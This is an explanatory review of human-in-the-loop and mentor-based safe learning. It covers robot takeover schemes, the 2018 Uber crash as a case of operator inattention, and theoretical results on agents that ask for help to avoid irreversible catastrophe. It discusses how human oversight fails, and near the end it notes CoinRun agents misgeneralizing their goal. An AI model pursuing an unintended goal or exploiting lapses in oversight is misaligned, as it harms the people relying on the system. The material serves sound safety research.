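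Over three rounds of practice and correction, the robot's success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent at erasing marks from a whiteboard (20 test attempts) and from 57 to 87 per cent at putting bread into a toaster (30 test attempts).

ROVE also penalizes the robot for needing help, but applies the penalty at the end of the adaptation period. When the researchers moved it to the start of the takeover and left the other settings unchanged, success at erasing fell from 65 to 50 per cent. They attribute the drop to the operator's hesitant movements being counted as part of the recovery. The difference is only three attempts out of 20, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

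### Letting a program decide when to help

In two studies from 2026, operators using HIL-SERL had to control the robot for a third to a half of all training steps. Both studies tried to hand most of this work to a program.

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a value function that rises from 0 to 1 as the robot completes its task. The program takes over when the average gain in value over the last eight steps, weighted towards recent steps, falls below 0.005 per step. It then searches a memory of earlier recoveries for the most similar situation and steers the robot towards the better state that followed. A person can still take over if this fails.

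Compared with HIL-SERL, UniIntervene raised the average success rate from 81 to 88 per cent and cut the share of training steps under human control from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent. Each method had only 100 test attempts across five tasks, so the gain in success could be due to chance. The reduction in human effort is clearer, although it doesn't count the work that went into the recorded attempts the program learned from in advance.

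Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the program may step in too early or too late if its value function is inaccurate. The program also stays fixed while the robot improves, so its estimate of when the robot needs help can become outdated.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, therefore train the program alongside the robot. It learns to choose between three sources of control:

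- the robot's own policy
- a controller that steers towards a point on a successful demonstration
- a task program that combines ready-made movements, such as closing the gripper

The program receives a small penalty each time it chooses either kind of help. It also regularly leaves the robot to act alone for a while, and these periods become longer if the robot makes enough progress along the demonstrated path. Without them, a program that had learned early on to choose help might keep choosing it even after the robot could manage alone.

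The two studies had different sets of tasks, so their results are best compared within each study:

| Study and method | Success in tests | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues: HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| Deng and colleagues: UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| Lin and colleagues: HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Lin and colleagues: UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| Lin and colleagues: UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

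The original UniIntervene again reduced human control, but this time its success rate was no higher than HIL-SERL's. With UniIntervene++, one robot's success rate at transferring a ring rose from 0 to 88 per cent during training, while the share of steps it controlled itself rose from 36 to 91 per cent.

UniIntervene++ still assisted the robot on an average of 56 per cent of training steps across all the tasks, about the same as HIL-SERL's 54 per cent. It replaced human help with automatic help without reducing the total. Much of the benefit also came from the task program. When Lin and colleagues removed it in tests on two tasks, the robots never succeeded at either. Somebody therefore has to supply a program that can already carry out much of the task.

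A person also remains responsible for stopping the robot in dangerous situations. The 0.8 per cent figure measures how often people control the robot, not how long they have to watch it.

### An operator who looked away

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was not undergoing reinforcement learning as it drove, but its operator, like the expert in a takeover scheme, had to watch a system still in development and take control if it failed.

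The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence of events:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian, but it never identified her correctly or predicted her path |
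| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent and relied on the operator to respond |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it crashed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It described the actual operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying close attention to a system that usually works.

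It also criticized Uber. The company had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking during tests, and its own system would not brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash. Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that could show whether operators were paying attention.

A small, constant κ describes this kind of failure poorly, because lapses of attention last for many steps. Suppose an operator looks away 10 per cent of the time and each step lasts a tenth of a second. If every step were an independent chance to notice a danger, the probability of missing it for five seconds would be 0.1⁵⁰, which is practically zero. But if the operator looks away for long stretches, that probability can approach 10 per cent.

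The chance of a missed takeover also depends on how the car reached its current state. An attentive operator would normally brake well before a pedestrian was one second away, so if the car gets that close without braking, the operator is probably not looking. The probability of a missed takeover in that state may therefore be close to 1, even if the average over the whole trip is low. For Li and colleagues' bound to hold, κ must cover that state too.

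The operator's attention may also decline as the agent improves. Suppose the agent's dangerous mistakes fall from one per hour to one per 1,000 hours, while the share that the operator misses rises from 1 to 20 per cent. Accidents then fall from one per 100 hours to one per 5,000 hours, a 50-fold improvement. If κ were constant, the improvement would be 1,000-fold. A designer can't tell from a single crash how quickly attention declines, and would have to measure it over long periods in which the agent needs no help.

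After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also kept the factory-fitted emergency braking available while its own system was driving. A takeover scheme could use similar monitoring to bring the agent to a safe stop when the expert looks away for too long.

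## Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

An expert who has to watch all the time will sometimes look away, and constant watching takes up much of the expert's time even when it works. If the agent can tell when it needs help, the expert only has to be available. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study such an agent in settings where a single error may be permanent, and they call the expert a mentor. When the agent asks for help, the mentor shows what they would do and the agent does it, so each question is a one-step takeover at the agent's request.

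Having a mentor act in the agent's place also demands less of the expert's judgement than overseeing the agent does. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that an overseer may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the overseer would never take those actions. A mentor only has to act safely and doesn't need to recognise the agent's mistakes.

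### Surviving every round

In each round, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks. The payoff of an action is the chance that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that there has been none so far. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T rounds:

chance of survival = payoff in round 1 × payoff in round 2 × … × payoff in round T

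Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against the mentor in the same situations:

shortfall = mentor's chance of survival − agent's chance of survival

Online learning is the study of agents that have to perform well while they learn. Its usual guarantee is that the average loss per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, which is far too weak when errors are permanent. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a 1 per cent risk in each round. Its chance of surviving 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Making the agent more careful on longer tasks helps only if the risk per round falls fast enough:

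| Risk per round | Survival over 100 rounds | Survival over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 1/T | 37% | 37% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 90% | 99% |

The average risk per round goes to zero in every row, but the total risk, which is T times that average, goes to zero only in the last row. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total shortfall to go to zero as T grows. T is the planned length of the task, not the time elapsed. The agent cannot undo a risk it has already run, so on a longer task it has to be more careful from the first round.

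The agent's only feedback is the mentor's answers. It never sees the payoffs, because in practice people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

### Why occasional questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues first prove that the goal is impossible in general. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor goes to zero, there are environments where the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

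Each situation in the construction is a random point on a line divided into equal sections. A coin toss for each section determines which of two actions is safe there. The wrong action is harmless at the ends of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is L divided by twice the number of sections. L is the limit on how quickly the risk can change along the line.

An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. If the agent asks far fewer questions than there are sections, it has to guess in most of them and is wrong about half the time. The following figures apply the construction with L = 1 to an agent that asks √T questions:

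| Rounds | Questions | Sections | Agent's chance of survival, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 32% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 31,600 | 2% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.0004% |

The number of sections has to suit the number of questions. With few sections, the agent could learn everything by asking once in each. With as many sections as rounds, wrong actions would be so mild that an agent that always chose wrongly would still survive with a probability of at least 61 per cent. Plaut and colleagues set the number of sections to the square root of the product of questions and rounds, which lies between these extremes. The result holds even if the agent knows L and every future situation in advance.

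This is a worst case, in which the mentor's rule becomes more complicated as the task gets longer. Assuming that the mentor follows a simpler rule avoids this case.

### An algorithm for a mentor with a learnable policy

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. One measure of how hard a class is to learn is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, the rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than x metres", with one rule for each x, have a VC dimension of 1. Some rules brake at a given distance and others don't, but with two distances, no rule brakes only for the farther obstacle. In the impossible example, the class contains every combination of answers across all the sections, so its dimension grows without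 limit.

A finite VC dimension is not enough if an adversary can choose each situation exactly. With the braking rules, the adversary can keep choosing a distance between the farthest obstacle for which the mentor is known to brake and the nearest for which the mentor is known not to. The agent then never does better than guessing. The theorem therefore covers two cases:

- **The situations are partly random and the VC dimension is finite.** No set of situations may come up more than 1/σ times as often as it would if all situations were equally likely. With σ = 0.1, a set that makes up 1 per cent of the possibilities can come up in at most 10 per cent of rounds.
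- **The Littlestone dimension is finite.** This is a stricter measure of difficulty that allows for an adversary. The braking rules, with any real number as x, fail it.

The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each candidate the same weight. In each round it does the following:

1. With a fixed probability p, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
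2. If it did not ask, it draws a candidate at random, with heavier candidates more likely, and looks at the action this candidate proposes.
3. It searches its records for a similar situation in which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If there is one within a distance r, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and records the answer.

A nearby situation in which the mentor did something else doesn't count as familiar in step 3.

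The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each one. Without the random questions, the agent could keep making the same small mistake in familiar situations until the risks added up, and if it didn't also ask about unfamiliar situations, a single mistake could be fatal.

### How the mistakes add up

The limit on harm comes from an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. For any two situations, here and there:

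payoff here of the mentor's action here − payoff here of the mentor's action there ≤ L × distance between here and there

If the agent copies an action that the mentor took within a distance r, it adds at most Lr to the risk. The chance of a catastrophe over many rounds is at most the sum of the risks in each, so

expected shortfall ≤ expected number of mistakes × L × r

The agent needs a smaller r on longer tasks. The table below applies the bounds in the proof to the simplest case, in which the situations lie on a line of length 1, there are two actions, and L and the Littlestone dimension are both 1.

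| Rounds | Rounds with a question, at most | Expected mistakes, at most | Added risk per mistake, at most | Shortfall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12% | 3,000 | 0.0001 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 3.4% | 43,000 | 0.000001 | 0.043 |
| 1 trillion | 1.0% | 570,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.006 |

As tasks get longer, the agent makes more mistakes, but the average harm per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. The shortfall and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question both go to zero, as the theorem requires.

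Convergence is much slower when situations have more features. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls only as T^(−1/(4n+2)), because the agent needs a recorded answer near every situation it may meet. With n = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound falls to 10 per cent after about 10⁴² rounds. The bound on the shortfall also stays above 1 for about that many rounds, even if every constant in it is 1, so it guarantees nothing on any realistic task.

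### What counts as similar

Local generalization depends on how the agent measures distance. Suppose a car can safely drift when it is 0.5 metres from a ditch, but drifting at 0.4 metres is always fatal. The risk rises from 0 to 1 over 0.1 metres, so L must be at least 10 per metre. If the risk jumped at an exact point, no finite L would be large enough.

In a later paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues discuss a similar case with X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry much the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the two spots should count as very different under a good measure of similarity, even though their sizes are close.

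The agent needs only the distance from its present situation to the nearest relevant one in its records, so it does not have to know L or how the measure works. The assumption is still essential, because without it any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal and the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even when situations are partly random and the VC dimension is finite.

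The theorem also requires that the mentor always give the same answer in the same situation and that the agent know the class of policies in advance. The main proof covers the case of two actions. With more than two, the agent runs a copy of the algorithm for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it. If the copies do not settle on an answer, the agent asks the mentor.

The algorithm also has to update a weight for each candidate policy. With a VC dimension of 10 and the settings for a million rounds in the table above, the paper's upper bound on the number of candidates is about 10⁵⁶.

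### Lasting consequences and rewards

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same situations, whatever the agent does. The model therefore leaves out an important kind of harm, in which an action leads to a worse situation later. On the toy road, a car in the ditch earns nothing no matter who drives it or how, so an agent that has driven into the ditch makes no further mistakes when compared with a mentor who is also in the ditch.

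In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent's actions determine what happens next, and the agent is never reset. It must also earn rewards. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and run separately for T steps, and the agent's loss is the mentor's total reward minus its own. If the mentor stays on the road and the agent drives into the ditch early on, the loss is almost as large as the mentor's total reward.

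No agent can reliably avoid irreversible mistakes by trial and error alone. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without a mentor to ask, the agent can only guess which is which, and it cannot recover from a wrong guess.

The proof builds the algorithm in stages, starting from any good method for predicting the mentor's actions when the mentor reveals the right answer every round. The agent then asks only in randomly chosen rounds, which increases the bound on its prediction errors by a factor of roughly one over the fraction of rounds chosen. Adding the familiarity check makes the total shortfall in safety go to zero, as before.

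The last stage changes nothing in the algorithm. The agent never uses the payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof chooses payoffs that describe the chance of moving into particular states. If the total shortfall is at most x for all such payoffs, then at every step the agent's chance of being in any given set of states is within x of the mentor's. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in different states loses at most x per step, or Tx in total. Choosing different actions from the mentor in those states adds at most x. Therefore

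loss in total reward ≤ (T + 1) × x

With x = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the agent loses at most about 100 out of a possible 10,000. As tasks get longer, the total loss can grow, but the average loss per step goes to zero.

The later algorithm also asks fewer questions. For random questions with probability p, the earlier bound on mistakes was proportional to 1/p², but the new one is proportional to 1/p because it uses the fact that one policy in the class matches the mentor exactly. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, this is how long it takes for the bounds on questions to fall to 10 per cent of rounds:

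| Numbers that describe a situation | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ rounds | 10⁴ rounds |
| 3 | 10¹⁴ rounds | 10⁸ rounds |
| 10 | 10⁴² rounds | 10²² rounds |

At ten rounds per second, 10⁸ rounds take about four months and 10²² take 30 trillion years. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples, so that the agent doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space.

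The new setting also makes the randomness condition harder to meet. A car that stays in the ditch is in the same state at every step, so its state is not random at all. This meets the condition only if the comparison distribution already gives that state considerable weight.

### Other guarantees with a mentor

In earlier work, the agent keeps a set of hypotheses about how the world works and asks the mentor when they leave too much doubt, rather than using similarity to decide when to ask.

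*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves that such an agent can approach the best possible return with few questions if the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and has at least a small chance of taking the best one. The agent can therefore become much better than its advisor. However, the proof covers only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions.

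Cohen and Hutter's agent plans for the worst case among the world models it finds most plausible. It asks the mentor for help when that case is hopeless or when the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking. If it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an event of a suitable kind that hasn't happened before.

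The designer doesn't have to list the bad events, which is useful when nobody can foresee them all. For any such event, the agent considers a world that behaves normally until the event happens and then gives no reward forever. Past experience cannot rule out this world, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids the event. But the calculations are intractable, and Cohen and Hutter don't say how quickly the agent comes to perform as well as the mentor.

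*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this idea and gives a rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.2 per cent chance of receiving −1,000 forever is enough for this. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn from what the mentor does.

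Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over T rounds, the number of rounds in which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). They also prove that the agent's own policy never causes a catastrophe before a mentor does, if a short enough program can recognise the catastrophe.

The safety result requires a large L, which weakens the performance result. Each extra bit in the program doubles the L that the safety proof requires, so a catastrophe that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of at least about 10³⁰. The bound on performance grows with L². Even with L = 1,000, one mentor and a good initial guess about the world, that bound guarantees nothing until about 10²¹ rounds. The agent is also impossible to compute exactly.

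The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. If a result requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent may avoid it for the same reason it avoids disasters. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest more adventurous mentors, but someone would then have to show that those mentors are safe.

### The mentor's mistakes

In both papers by Plaut and his coauthors, the agent learns only from the mentor's actions and is measured against the mentor. If the mentor has a 0.01 per cent risk of catastrophe per round, the mentor's chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is 37 per cent, and an agent that learned perfectly would have the same chance. Over 100,000 rounds, the mentor's chance falls to 0.0045 per cent. An agent that was certain to cause a catastrophe would then fall only 0.0045 percentage points short of the mentor, so the guarantee would be worthless.

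Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the system. Their bounds also apply to tasks of a fixed length, so they can still be useful when the mentor would eventually fail but probably not before the task ends.

The proofs assume that one policy in the class matches every answer the mentor gives, which may not be true of a mentor who is usually right but sometimes careless. The algorithm would also record a wrong answer like any other. The bad action would then look familiar in similar situations, so the agent could repeat it there without asking.

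### When nobody answers in time

The models also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. This is realistic for a medical diagnosis but not for an emergency on the road. Uber's test car determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. A mentor who had not been watching would have had to understand the scene and respond within that time. The agent would have to ask much earlier, when the danger was less obvious, or someone would already have to be watching.

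*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing. In each round, the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining earns zero and teaches it nothing. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in a situation the agent knows, and its reward can change by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation.

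Caution is necessary in this model because an agent that always acts in the first round, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution cannot always succeed. Suppose L is 1 and the agent faces 1,000 situations, all 1,000 units from the familiar one. The agent has no safe way to find out whether its policy works there. Trying the policy once could lose 999, while never trying it could forfeit 1,000 in rewards if the policy would have worked perfectly.

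Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation. It stops acting in any part of that region where the results show that the policy does harm. The region is larger for longer tasks. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent's average loss goes to zero. As in the papers with a mentor, the bound becomes much weaker as the number of features grows. The method also needs a safe way to do nothing, which a surgical robot may have before an operation but not halfway through one.

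### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

All of these methods rely on the agent to recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. The guarantee in the 2025 paper requires knowing the exact distances between situations. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

Even rare detection failures matter because the total risk has to go to zero. Suppose the detector overlooks a deadly situation once in 100,000 rounds on average. The chance of surviving a million rounds is then about 0.005 per cent, however good the mentor is. Any constant failure rate has the same effect on a long enough task, so the detector has to become more reliable as the task gets longer.

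The agent could instead learn when to ask. In Xue, An and Yan's driving experiments, the gate learned this from a person's feedback. But an agent may have no chance to practise with its expert beforehand. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this case. The agent trains without an expert, then has to decide when to hand over control in a changed environment, with a penalty for each request.

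Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let an agent ask for help in CoinRun, a video game in which agents meant to collect a coin tend to learn a different goal. The two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not afterwards. Being able to ask for help consistently improved the agent's performance. However, when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. That state did not seem to represent the coin at all, so a detector that relied on it could not detect that the coin had moved.
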